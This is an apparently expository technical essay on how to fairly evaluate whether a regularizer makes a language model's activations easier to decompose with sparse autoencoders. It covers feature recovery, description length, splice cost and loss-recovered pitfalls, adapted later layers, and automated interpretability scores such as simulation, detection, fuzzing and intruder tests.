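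If a regularizer raises explained variance, the whole improvement could come from frequent features. Equal curves don't prove that a regularizer failed, since two dictionaries with the same score can differ about fivefold in how many features they recover.

The experiment doesn't show that dictionaries for real language models miss more than 90% of the features. Its artificial features were independent and had random directions, while a real model's features are correlated and training may arrange their directions more conveniently. Twenty active features is also a lot for 100 dimensions. In the same study's Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, the number of active latents was only 3 to 14% of the number of dimensions, though the model's true number of active features is unknown.

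Recovery seems to be easier when fewer features are active together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves, under some assumptions about the features' directions, that the correct dictionary is an optimal solution when features are so rare that almost no two occur at once. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested a small network with 32 features in 8 dimensions, each active 5% of the time. TopK had a better frontier than an L1 dictionary at every L0 tested. It also recovered more features at an L0 of about 4, finding all 22 that the network represented well, compared with 77% for L1.

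Feature recovery can be much worse when features are correlated. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran 200 fits on artificial data in which some features occur only alongside others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the runs recovered the full set of features. The median cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.5 to 0.7. The dictionaries used roughly ten times as many latents per input as there were active features. Nobody could have detected this excess with real activations, because the true number of active features is unknown.

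The experiments also disagree about which kind of dictionary recovers features best. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka dictionaries usually had the best recovery despite poor explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues used the same artificial data with their own training settings and a slightly different recovery score, and Matryoshka came last on both measures. TopK came first, as in their main experiment, but on real activations it did little better than versions of itself with partly random, frozen weights. They suspect that it succeeded on the artificial data only because that data is simplified. Choosing TopK therefore may not solve the recovery problem, and using two kinds of dictionary on both models is safer.

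### Description length

L0 doesn't account for the size of the dictionary. A very large dictionary can describe each token with few latents, but a person then has many more latents to learn. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes instead measuring the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone who already has the dictionary, which takes into account both the number of active latents and the dictionary size.

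For each active latent, the sender has to state which one it is and how strongly it is active. Picking one latent out of D takes log₂ D bits, and its value takes B bits, so the cost per token is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For a GPT-2 dictionary with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, this is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activation numbers directly, at the same precision, would take 5,376 bits.

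Suppose a dictionary with 200,000 latents achieves the same reconstruction with an L0 of 60. It looks better on the frontier, but its description length is 60 × (7 + 17.6), or about 1,477 bits. The larger dictionary would give a shorter description only if its L0 fell to 57 or below.

When two dictionaries have the same number of latents and the same precision, this formula just multiplies L0 by a constant and adds no information. A fair comparison between a regularized model and its control usually has equal dictionary sizes, so the formula helps mainly when the evaluator also sweeps the size. A more exact version remains useful at equal sizes. It replaces the upper bound with the entropy of each latent, which is the average number of bits needed to send its value when the receiver knows how often each value occurs. For a latent that is simply on or off, and on with probability p, the entropy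 is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Ayonrinde and colleagues use this to show how L0 can favour an unnecessary latent. In their example, two independent features are each present 10% of the time. A dictionary with one latent for each has an L0 of 0.20 and a description length of 2H(0.10), or 0.938 bits. A dictionary with three latents, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", has a lower L0 of 0.19 but a higher description length of 2H(0.09) + H(0.01), or 0.954 bits. If the features nearly always occurred together, description length would favour the latent for "both" too, which seems reasonable.

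To apply the method, the evaluator sets an acceptable level of error and trains dictionaries of several sizes that meet it. The evaluator then rounds the latents' values as coarsely as the error limit allows, calculates the entropies, and chooses the dictionary with the shortest description. When Ayonrinde and colleagues did this for images of handwritten digits, the shortest description came from latents that resembled pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries learned nearly whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments. This is encouraging, but it is one simple dataset, and which latents are meaningful was judged by eye.

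The method requires many training runs, and it can compare only dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* points out that it therefore can't be used to choose the best L0 for a dictionary of a given size.

The formula also handles lookup tables less well than the paper suggests. A table with an entry for every possible 128-token text has an L0 of 1. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so picking an entry takes about 1,999 bits, and the formula gives a total of about 2,006 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies by B instead of adding it.) That is only 43% more than the total for the ordinary dictionary, which explains 93% of the variance, whereas the table is exact. The real objection to the table is its enormous size, but the formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, on the grounds that it is sent only once.

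Above all, a short description does not show that a model is easier to decompose, because a model that has lost features or has a few dominant directions also takes fewer bits to describe. In the earlier example, the regularized model needs 5 latents to reach an explained variance of 0.90, and the control needs 45. With a dictionary of 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, the descriptions take about 108 and 972 bits respectively, although both models have the same sparse features.

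## Putting reconstructions back into the model

Squared error and explained variance measure how close a reconstruction is to the true activation vector. They give the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, but the later layers may depend heavily on a low-variance direction and not at all on a high-variance one. Evaluators can account for this by putting the reconstruction back into the model and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. The result depends on the later layers as well as the dictionary, so a change in either can improve it.

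### Splicing in a dictionary

The procedure takes two runs over the same held-out text:

1. Run the model normally and record its cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next.
2. Run it again, but at one layer replace each activation vector x with the dictionary's reconstruction x̂, and let the later layers continue from there. The loss on this run is the spliced loss.

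The quantity to measure is the rise from the first loss to the second. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call it the splice cost, and *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU dictionaries, uses it as its main measure of fidelity. The unit is the nat because the loss uses the natural logarithm. A splice cost of 0.10 nats means the probability of the correct token falls by about 10% on a typical token.

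Cross-entropy looks only at the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Lyon" 0.3 and "London" 0.1. With the dictionary in place, "Paris" keeps its 0.6 but the other two swap. If the next token is "Paris", the loss doesn't change at all. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the original model's probability for each possible token and q is the spliced model's. In this example the divergence is 0.22 nats. KL is never negative, whereas splicing can lower the cross-entropy on some tokens and cancel out rises on others. Both are worth reporting, because KL measures how far the outputs moved and the change in cross-entropy measures how much worse the predictions became.

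One advantage of splice cost over raw squared error is that it stays the same if a regularizer halves the activations, the later weights double to compensate, and the dictionary is scaled to match. Splice cost can also reveal differences between dictionaries that squared error misses. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues compared dictionaries on GPT-2 at the same L0 and found that, for a given squared error, TopK dictionaries had a lower spliced loss than other kinds.

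It doesn't remove the problem of dominant directions, though. Many language models have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. When they removed the direction before training the dictionary and added it back to the reconstruction, the damage from splicing fell by up to 44% in the affected models, with the same number of active latents.

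A regularizer that only suppressed massive activations might therefore reduce the increase in loss from splicing in reconstructions. To test for this, an evaluator can remove those activations from both models in the same way and see whether the regularized model still does better. Leaving out the first token of each text is simpler but less dependable. In Delisle and Tan's tests, it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen stayed at 99.7%.

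### How "loss recovered" can mislead

A splice cost of 0.20 nats is hard to judge on its own, so many papers convert it into a score between 0 and 1. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual definition, which is equivalent to

loss recovered = (Z − S) / (Z − B)

B is the model's original loss, S is the spliced loss, and Z is the loss after zero ablation, which replaces the activations with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the score can also be negative if the reconstruction raises the loss more than zeros would.

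The trouble is that Z belongs to the model, and a regularizer can change it. Consider these invented results:

| | Control | Regularized |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| Spliced loss | 3.20 | 3.35 |
| Splice cost | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Loss after zero ablation | 10.00 | 14.00 |
| Loss recovered (zero ablation) | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| Loss after mean ablation | 7.00 | 7.10 |
| Loss recovered (mean ablation) | 0.950 | 0.938 |

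The regularized model starts with a higher loss, and splicing raises its loss by more. It still gets the better score under zero ablation, because that increase is divided by 10.9 nats rather than 7.

The ablated loss, Z, only measures how badly the model predicts without any information about the text. If zeros replace the whole residual stream at every position, none of that information reaches the later layers, so they must make the same prediction every time. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so a model with that vocabulary and an ablated loss of 14 is doing worse than a uniform guess. That may mean its later layers rely on a constant offset in the activations, which has nothing to do with how easily a dictionary can separate the features.

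Mean ablation replaces every activation vector with the average one instead. This keeps the constant offset and removes only what varies from token to token, so it usually gives a less extreme loss and a stricter score. In the table it puts the two models in the right order, but only because their mean-ablated losses happen to be close. The later layers still get no token-specific information from the ablated activations, and for another pair of models this could raise one loss much more than the other.

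*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, uses a different denominator. It divides the splice cost by the original loss, so a score of 0 means the loss has doubled. On that scale the control scores 0.933 and the regularized model 0.919. Because denominators vary, scores from different papers can't be compared without the raw losses. An evaluator should report the original loss, the spliced loss and the difference, and treat any version of loss recovered as optional.

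Gao and colleagues objected to zero ablation for a related reason, which is that it damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Their dictionary of 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. They proposed measuring instead how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the spliced loss. This was about 10% of GPT-4's compute, which makes the reconstruction look much worse than the 98.2% figure does.

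The same conversion works for a regularized model if the evaluator has already trained controls of several sizes. If their loss falls by 0.25 nats for every tenfold increase in compute, the control's splice cost of 0.20 corresponds to keeping 16% of its compute, and the regularized model's 0.25 corresponds to keeping 10%. These percentages give only a sense of scale, because a large model with a dictionary inside it makes different mistakes from a small model with the same loss.

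### Replacing every layer at once

Researchers need dictionaries at many layers to explain a whole computation. Compound loss is the model's loss when reconstructions replace the activations at all the chosen layers in the same run. Each dictionary after the first then receives activations that all the earlier ones have distorted, so a set of dictionaries can work badly together even if each works well alone.

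It is useful to compare the compound rise in loss with the sum of the rises from each splice alone. If five dictionaries each raise the loss by 0.05 nats alone but together raise it by 0.60, more than half of the combined rise comes from errors building on one another. A regularizer could lower the separate rises without changing this interaction, so both are worth measuring, as in the Shakespeare experiment. The two models need the same number of dictionaries at the same depths, and the horizontal axis should show the total L0 across layers.

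Compound loss can be very high in an ordinary model. When Chen and colleagues put seven dictionaries into Llama-3.1-8B, its loss was 7.83 nats, about the same as choosing at random among 2,500 equally likely tokens. After they fine-tuned the model around the dictionaries, the loss fell to 2.78 nats, equivalent to about 16 tokens. The fine-tuned model runs much better with the dictionaries inside it, but their experiments with a single dictionary show why this doesn't necessarily mean its activations are easier to decompose.

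### When the later layers adapt

In the single-dictionary experiments on Gemma 2, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model with low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, so training adjusts far fewer numbers. They trained the adapters to make the model's outputs with the dictionary in place match the original model's outputs, as measured by KL divergence. This reduced the splice cost by 30 to 55%, which would take a splice cost of 0.20 nats to between 0.09 and 0.14.

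With JumpReLU dictionaries, they adapted only the layers after the dictionary. Karvonen (2025) explains why in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. Training can't directly penalise L0, the number of active latents, so adapters placed before a JumpReLU dictionary can improve results just by making more latents active. A TopK dictionary has a fixed number of active latents, so adapters can go anywhere in the model.

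Because of this restriction, the activations, latents and reconstructions in the JumpReLU runs did not change, and neither did L0 or explained variance. The whole improvement in spliced loss came from later layers learning to use the reconstruction.

Adapting only the layer immediately after the dictionary gave 88% of the improvement that came from adapting all the later layers, and adapting a single layer further away helped less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may be fairly simple, and Karvonen's follow-up work supports this. He left the language model unchanged and briefly fine-tuned the dictionary on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence, which cut the gap by 20 to 50%. Inserting a small linear or two-layer correction after the dictionary achieved about 60% of that gain, but adding one to an already fine-tuned dictionary achieved almost nothing more. He concludes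 that dictionaries trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct.

When splicing in a reconstruction raises the loss, part of the increase probably comes from a small mismatch between the reconstruction and the later layers, rather than from features the dictionary failed to find. A regularizer might reduce only this mismatch. One way to test for this is to give the dictionaries on both models the same short fine-tuning. If the regularized model's advantage disappears, the mismatch probably caused most of it.

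The risk is greatest when a training method passes reconstructions through the model, because the later layers are then constantly trained to use them. To produce codebook features, Tamkin and colleagues trained the model's weights together with the codebook. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes these features as similar to a dictionary. The penalty in the Shakespeare experiment acted on the activations and did not change the ordinary forward pass, so the later layers were not trained to use reconstructions. They could still have become more tolerant of errors in general.

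### What activation distances can show

Braun and colleagues had worried that training to match outputs might change how the later layers compute those outputs. Chen and colleagues tested this on 500,000 tokens by comparing the activations after the dictionary with those of the original model at the same layers. Adaptation made the distances slightly smaller and the cosine similarities slightly higher. The adapted model also kept its general capabilities.

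This is a good answer to the worry about a different path. The adapters seem to have corrected the reconstruction's errors, bringing the later activations back towards their usual values, and they did not damage the model. That matters to anyone who wants to run a model with a dictionary inside it, but it doesn't show that the activations entering the dictionary became easier to decompose.

The worry was well founded. Braun and colleagues froze GPT-2 small and trained "end-to-end" dictionaries to match its outputs instead of its activations. At layer 6, one such dictionary had a splice cost of 0.144 nats with an average of 27.5 active latents, while an ordinary dictionary needed 69.4 active latents to do equally well. But the end-to-end dictionary's reconstructions led to activations much further from the original model's at every later layer, and dictionaries trained from different seeds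 learned quite different features. Many sets of directions seem to produce nearly the same outputs.

To fix this, they added a penalty for errors in the later activations. The resulting dictionaries kept most of the improvement in L0, kept later activations much closer to the originals, and learned similar features from different seeds. An evaluator can check the same errors by measuring the squared error at each later layer after splicing and dividing it by that layer's variance. If splice cost falls but these errors grow, the model is probably recovering its outputs through an unusual computation.

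Braun and colleagues also considered whether optimizing splice cost makes it useless as a measure. They argued that a good explanation of a network should account for its performance, so optimizing for that directly makes sense. This is reasonable when the network is fixed. But a regularizer also changes the network, so it can improve the score by making the network's performance less sensitive to reconstruction errors instead of improving the explanation.

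Model stitching is a more extreme example of how good performance can mislead. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, and researchers have often taken success to mean that the two networks represent similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network on patches of plain colour and another on greyscale handwritten digits. They then trained a stitch to connect the colour network to the digit network's later layers, using images without digits. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, above the digit network's 99.0% on digits. Stitching even worked with clusters of random noise.

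This shows that a small amount of training can make later layers produce the right outputs from information they never used before. Good outputs are therefore weak evidence about a representation if the layers producing them had a chance to adapt to it. It doesn't mean that a language model could run on noise, because sorting inputs into ten well-separated groups is far easier than predicting text.

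### Separating better reconstructions from more tolerant layers

For small errors that don't consistently push the loss in one direction, the average splice cost is roughly

q × ‖x − x̂‖²

where q is how sensitive the later layers are to errors of that kind. A regularizer can reduce the cost by 30% by making the errors smaller, or by making q smaller, or by some combination. Several checks can help to tell these apart.

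The most direct check is possible when the regularized model was fine-tuned from an existing one. The evaluator combines the regularized model's early layers and dictionary with the original model's later layers, then measures the loss twice, once with the reconstructions spliced in and once with the true activations. The second measurement is needed because the early layers may have changed in ways that no longer suit the original later layers. The difference between the two losses is the increase caused by splicing when the later layers have not adapted. For Chen and colleagues' JumpReLU runs, this would be exactly the increase they started with, so the whole improvement would disappear.

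If the early layers have changed a lot, the combination may work too badly to be informative. The evaluator can add a trained stitch at that point. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) treats this as a compromise between plugging a representation in directly and fine-tuning the whole network. It is safer to train the stitch only on true activations, because a stitch that learns from reconstructions can also learn to correct them, which brings back the original problem. A model trained from scratch has no original later layers, but the evaluator can freeze the early layers of both models, train new later layers on their true activations, and splice the reconstructions into those. This takes a lot of compute unless the model is small.

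A check that takes less work is to measure the gain with the fresh dictionaries that a fair comparison already needs. At least one should be of a different kind, because layers that have adapted to one TopK dictionary may also work well with another. If the gain is much smaller with the fresh dictionaries than with the original, the later layers had probably adapted to the original. If the gain stays the same, the later layers may still have become tolerant of reconstruction errors in general.

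An evaluator can measure a model's general tolerance to perturbation by adding noise to its true activations, without using a dictionary. The noise should be the same size in both models relative to the spread of their activations. Suppose the increase in loss from splicing in reconstructions falls from 0.10 in the control to 0.07 in the regularized model, and the increase from adding noise falls from 0.060 to 0.042. Both fell by 30%, so greater tolerance could account for the entire gain. If the increase from noise had stayed at 0.060, tolerance would be a much less likely explanation.

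The choice of noise matters. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports Gurnee's finding that reconstruction errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same size. Heimersheim and two co-authors later found that this difference disappeared with another kind of random change. The model may barely use completely random directions, so it is better to include some realistic changes as well, such as moving one token's activation vector a short way towards another's. If the two kinds of noise give different results, the evaluator can't confidently rule out tolerance.

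### Loss by token

A small average rise in loss can also include severe damage on a few tokens. Suppose splicing raises the control's loss by 0.10 nats on each of 1,000 tokens. In the regularized model, it raises the loss by 0.02 nats on 980 tokens and by 3 nats on the other 20. The regularized model's average rise is smaller, at 0.08 nats, but on those 20 tokens the probability of the correct answer is about 20 times lower than before splicing. If those tokens are all names, or all closing brackets in code, the dictionary has probably missed something the model needs.

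Chen and colleagues' adapters lowered the average spliced loss but raised it on 37% of tokens. Since both models see the same text, an evaluator can calculate how much splicing raises each token's loss in both models, then plot the two distributions and report the median and 99th percentile along with the average. It also helps to group tokens by rarity, position and type, keeping the first position separate because of massive activations. A gain that comes almost entirely from common words, or from the first token of each text, doesn't support a claim about the whole model.

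## Scoring how interpretable the latents are

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and barely raise the model's loss even if nobody can say what its latents stand for. Interpretability scores measure how well a person or a language model can find a pattern in the text on which a latent is active, or use a description of that pattern to predict where else the latent will be active. The scores depend heavily on which text the judge sees.

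### Blind human rating and the softmax linear unit study

The simplest method is to show people text that activates a neuron or latent and ask whether they see a pattern. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used it in an early test of whether a change to training can make a model easier to interpret. They changed the activation function, the nonlinear step that a transformer applies to its neurons, to

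SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns the vector x into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest entries. If one neuron has a value of 4 and three others have 0, SoLU leaves the vector almost unchanged. If all four have a value of 1, each falls to 1/4. SoLU therefore shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, which pushes training toward putting each feature on its own neuron.

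SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalization after it, which rescales the vector to a standard size. The resulting models performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

They compared the two kinds of model at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, and drew 60 random neurons from each model. Some of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, with the firing tokens highlighted. The rater had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

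In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of that difference is about 9 percentage points, so the largest model may not have improved. The researchers also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra normalization but not SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the baseline and SoLU models, so the normalization may account for part of the increase.

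The size of the gain also depended on the rater. One rater, who seemed less willing to ignore weak firings, found about 20% of the ordinary models' neurons interpretable, while the other two found about 40%.

The raters saw only the activations before normalization, so they may have missed features that appear in weak activations. SoLU shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, but the normalization can make it large again before it reaches the next layer. To check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Its weak activations were much more likely to be on unrelated text after normalization than before. This check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that SoLU made some features easier to see and hid others.

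Elhage and colleagues have since added a note that they are "more pessimistic about this metric". They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning when it fires strongly would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt that this holds, especially when researchers try to make the strongest activations clearer, and they now consider the metric a poor guide for experiments on model design. They cite *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which examined the full range of activation strengths instead.

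### Describing a latent and simulating its activations

Human raters can cover only a few hundred neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the work to GPT-4:

1. An explainer model sees passages along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
2. A simulator model sees the description and some passages, but not the activations, and predicts the activation on every token.
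3. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p, taken over all the tokens together:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

A score of 1 means the predictions match the activations apart from their scale and offset, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A regularizer can't raise this score just by shrinking the activations.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly. The high scores were also unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons fire on all and only the text that fits their descriptions, and found the descriptions far from accurate even for the 0.6% that GPT-4 itself rated highest.

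One weakness is that the scoring set mixes passages that activate the neuron most strongly with random ones, so a simulator can do fairly well by recognising which passages are active, without knowing which tokens are. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured this on 400 of the neurons. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average. Predicting a passage's true average activation for every token in it would score 0.288, even though this doesn't distinguish between tokens within a passage. An evaluator can separate the two skills by subtracting each passage's average from both the activations and the predictions, then recalculating the correlation.

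### Detection and fuzzing

A latent is zero on almost every token, so most of the work in predicting its activations is predicting whether it is active at all. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* to build two tests that need less compute. Both start with a written description of the latent.

In detection, the judge sees the description and a set of short contexts, and decides which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each context have marks around them, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. A common way to score either test is balanced accuracy:

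balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active contexts accepted + share of inactive contexts rejected)

Paulo and colleagues divided each latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength and took ten contexts from each, to cover weak activations as well as strong ones. They added 100 contexts on which the latent was inactive. Guessing scores 0.5 on this balanced set.

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent fires on "return" only in text about investments, and its description is "the word 'return'". The description will score well on fuzzing because it identifies the right token, but worse on detection if some inactive contexts use the word in other ways.

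Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted their contexts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection, which take less compute than simulation, seem to lose little accuracy, at least by this standard.

### Tests that need no written description

A latent can get a low score because the explainer wrote a bad description of a clear pattern. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this by removing the description. A judge sees five 32-token examples, four that activate the latent and one intruder that activates other latents but not this one. The four active examples come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths. They have their active tokens highlighted, and the intruder has random tokens highlighted.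 The judge tries to pick the intruder. The latent's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over all ten strength levels, and random guessing would give an average score of 20%.

The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents and averaged 65%, or 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that a language model can stand in for people on this task, though the sample was small and the researchers were the only people tested.

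They also tried a version that needs no language model as judge. A small embedding model turns each context into a vector, and the score measures whether active contexts are more similar to one another than to inactive ones. This version is very fast, but most scores were close to chance, and their correlation with the human results was only 0.48.

### How the inactive contexts change a score

Detection scores depend heavily on which inactive contexts the judge sees. Suppose a latent fires on prices in US dollars. One explainer describes it as "numbers", and another as "prices in US dollars". The evaluator tests both descriptions against random text, then against near misses, which are contexts that resemble the active ones but don't activate the latent. The near misses here are dates, ages, page numbers and prices in euros.

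| | "Numbers" | "Prices in US dollars" |
|---|---|---|
| Active contexts accepted | 100% | 95% |
| Random contexts rejected | 90% | 99% |
| Near misses rejected | 10% | 91% |
| Balanced accuracy, random text | 95% | 97% |
| Balanced accuracy, near misses | 55% | 93% |

With random text, the two descriptions score almost the same, because most random contexts contain no numbers and both descriptions rule them out. With near misses, "numbers" scores barely better than guessing. It also predicts activation poorly in practice. If one context in 1,000 activates the latent and one in ten contains a number, only about 1% of the contexts with numbers activate the latent.

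This weakness was extreme in the SoLU ratings, because raters saw inactive cases only if they happened to appear in the same passages as active ones. A neuron that fired on only some cases of a pattern could easily be rated interpretable.

In a human test in *SAEExplainer* (2026), the annotator sees a description of a latent and two texts with similar meanings. One text strongly activates the latent, the other (the near miss) doesn't activate it at all, and the annotator chooses the one they think is active. To compare a regularized model with its control, an evaluator should find near misses for both with the same text-similarity tool. If the near misses come from each dictionary's own related latents, the test may be harder for one model's latents than for the other's.

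### How scores rise without better understanding

A regularizer can raise the average score by producing more latents that respond to a single token. A latent that fires on every "the" is easy to describe and predict, but we learn little from it about how the model works. OpenAI notes that most of its well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". To check for this, an evaluator can predict each latent's activation from the current token alone, using the latent's average activation on that token in other text. If the regularized model's advantage disappears among latents that this method predicts badly, the gain probably came from token detectors.

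The choice of latents can matter as much as the choice of text. Most pipelines can score only latents that fire often enough to provide examples, which excludes a different share of each dictionary. Paulo and colleagues collected activations from 10 million tokens for two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries. About 30% of latents in the 131,000-latent dictionary fired no more than 200 times, and half of those never fired, while only about 10% in the 16,000-latent dictionary fired fewer than 200 times. Sampling latents in proportion to how often they fire also favours common patterns.

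*Training for Interpretability*, an essay about experiments on a small language model, shows how much dead units could matter. Its author allowed only the 10% most active neurons in each layer to fire, then inspected 20 neurons from this model and 20 from a control. In the constrained model, 45% had one clear meaning, compared with 25% in the control. With samples this small, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. About 35% of the constrained model's neurons were dead, meaning they never fired. If the sample included only neurons that fire, then only about 29% of all the model's neurons would have one clear meaning, and most of the gain disappears. Evaluators should report the share of dead and rarely active latents next to the average score, and count latents that the judge can't interpret as failures instead of dropping them.

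A stronger judge also raises scores. In OpenAI's experiments, more capable explainers produced better descriptions, and Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower detection and fuzzing scores. On the intruder test, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was right 27% of the time, barely above chance. The evaluator therefore needs to score both the new regularized model and the control with the same judge and prompt, rather than reuse the control's published score from an older judge.

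Other details of the procedure can affect scores more than the kind of dictionary does. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the kind of dictionary did, for every metric and both models tested. For simulation on the model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the kind of dictionary for less than 7%.

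Much of the noise from the random draw affects individual latents and should largely average out over a few hundred of them. The average can also change with the source of the text, as it did on Pythia, where the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four text collections. Both models therefore need to be scored on the same text with the same sampling rules. Lists of the "most interpretable latents" are much less reliable than averages, because with detection or simulation, the top ten from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another little more than they would by chance.

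Some tests contain clues to the right answers. Chen studied fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents. Most active contexts had their strongest token exactly in the centre. A rule that ignored the description and accepted any context with a marked centre token reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language-model judges averaged 0.838. A rule that only counted the marks did nearly as well, at 0.969. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. Chen found no clear sign that the judges used the position of the marks, though few examples could test this, and it is unclear whether they used the count.

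These clues could bias a comparison, since a regularizer that makes latents fire on fewer tokens would also change the number of marks. One safeguard is to shuffle the descriptions among the latents and score them again. When Chen ran a simulation test on text without the position clue, an 8-billion-parameter simulator scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it was using the descriptions. Shuffling can't catch every problem, because dictionaries trained on randomized models can also score well.

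### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour that the high-scoring latents account for. The average score can be high even when coverage is low if the latents that matter most to the model's predictions are the hardest to describe.

An evaluator can measure coverage by splicing in the dictionary while keeping only the latents that score above a threshold chosen in advance. The other latents stay at their average values. Let K be the loss on this run, S the loss with the whole dictionary, and M the loss with every latent at its average. Then:

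coverage = (M − K) / (M − S)

Suppose 60% of the control's latents and 75% of the regularized model's pass the threshold. These are the resulting increases over each model's original loss, in nats:

| | Control | Regularized |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only well-scored latents | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Every latent at its average | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Coverage | 85% | 72.5% |

More of the regularized model's latents are interpretable, but together they account for less of its predictions. M can differ between real models, just as the ablated loss can in the loss recovered score, so it is best to report the raw losses too. The damage from splicing in the whole dictionary reflects further behaviour that no latent explains.

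Measuring coverage this way requires scoring every latent. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents by detection with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost only about $590.

A description can pass a detection test without capturing everything a latent does. A more demanding test replaces the latents' true values with values that a language model predicts from the descriptions, then checks how well the original model still works. Paulo and Belrose report mostly negative results from their earlier attempt at this test. Current descriptions may leave out much of what the model uses, even when they score well.

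### Do higher scores predict better steering?

People often want interpretable latents so that they can control a model. One way to do this is steering, which adds a latent's decoder column to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether dictionaries with higher interpretability scores are better for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 dictionaries, covering three language models, five kinds of dictionary and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820.

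The study measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score, which is a form of detection. An earlier version of the study, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), describes the procedure. The judge writes a description of each latent from 15 windows of 21 tokens each, then uses it to pick out the active windows among 14 new ones. The score is the share of the 14 that the judge classifies correctly, averaged over 100 latents. If ten of the 14 windows were inactive, a judge that picked none would still score 71%.

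For steering, a language model rated the steered outputs from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

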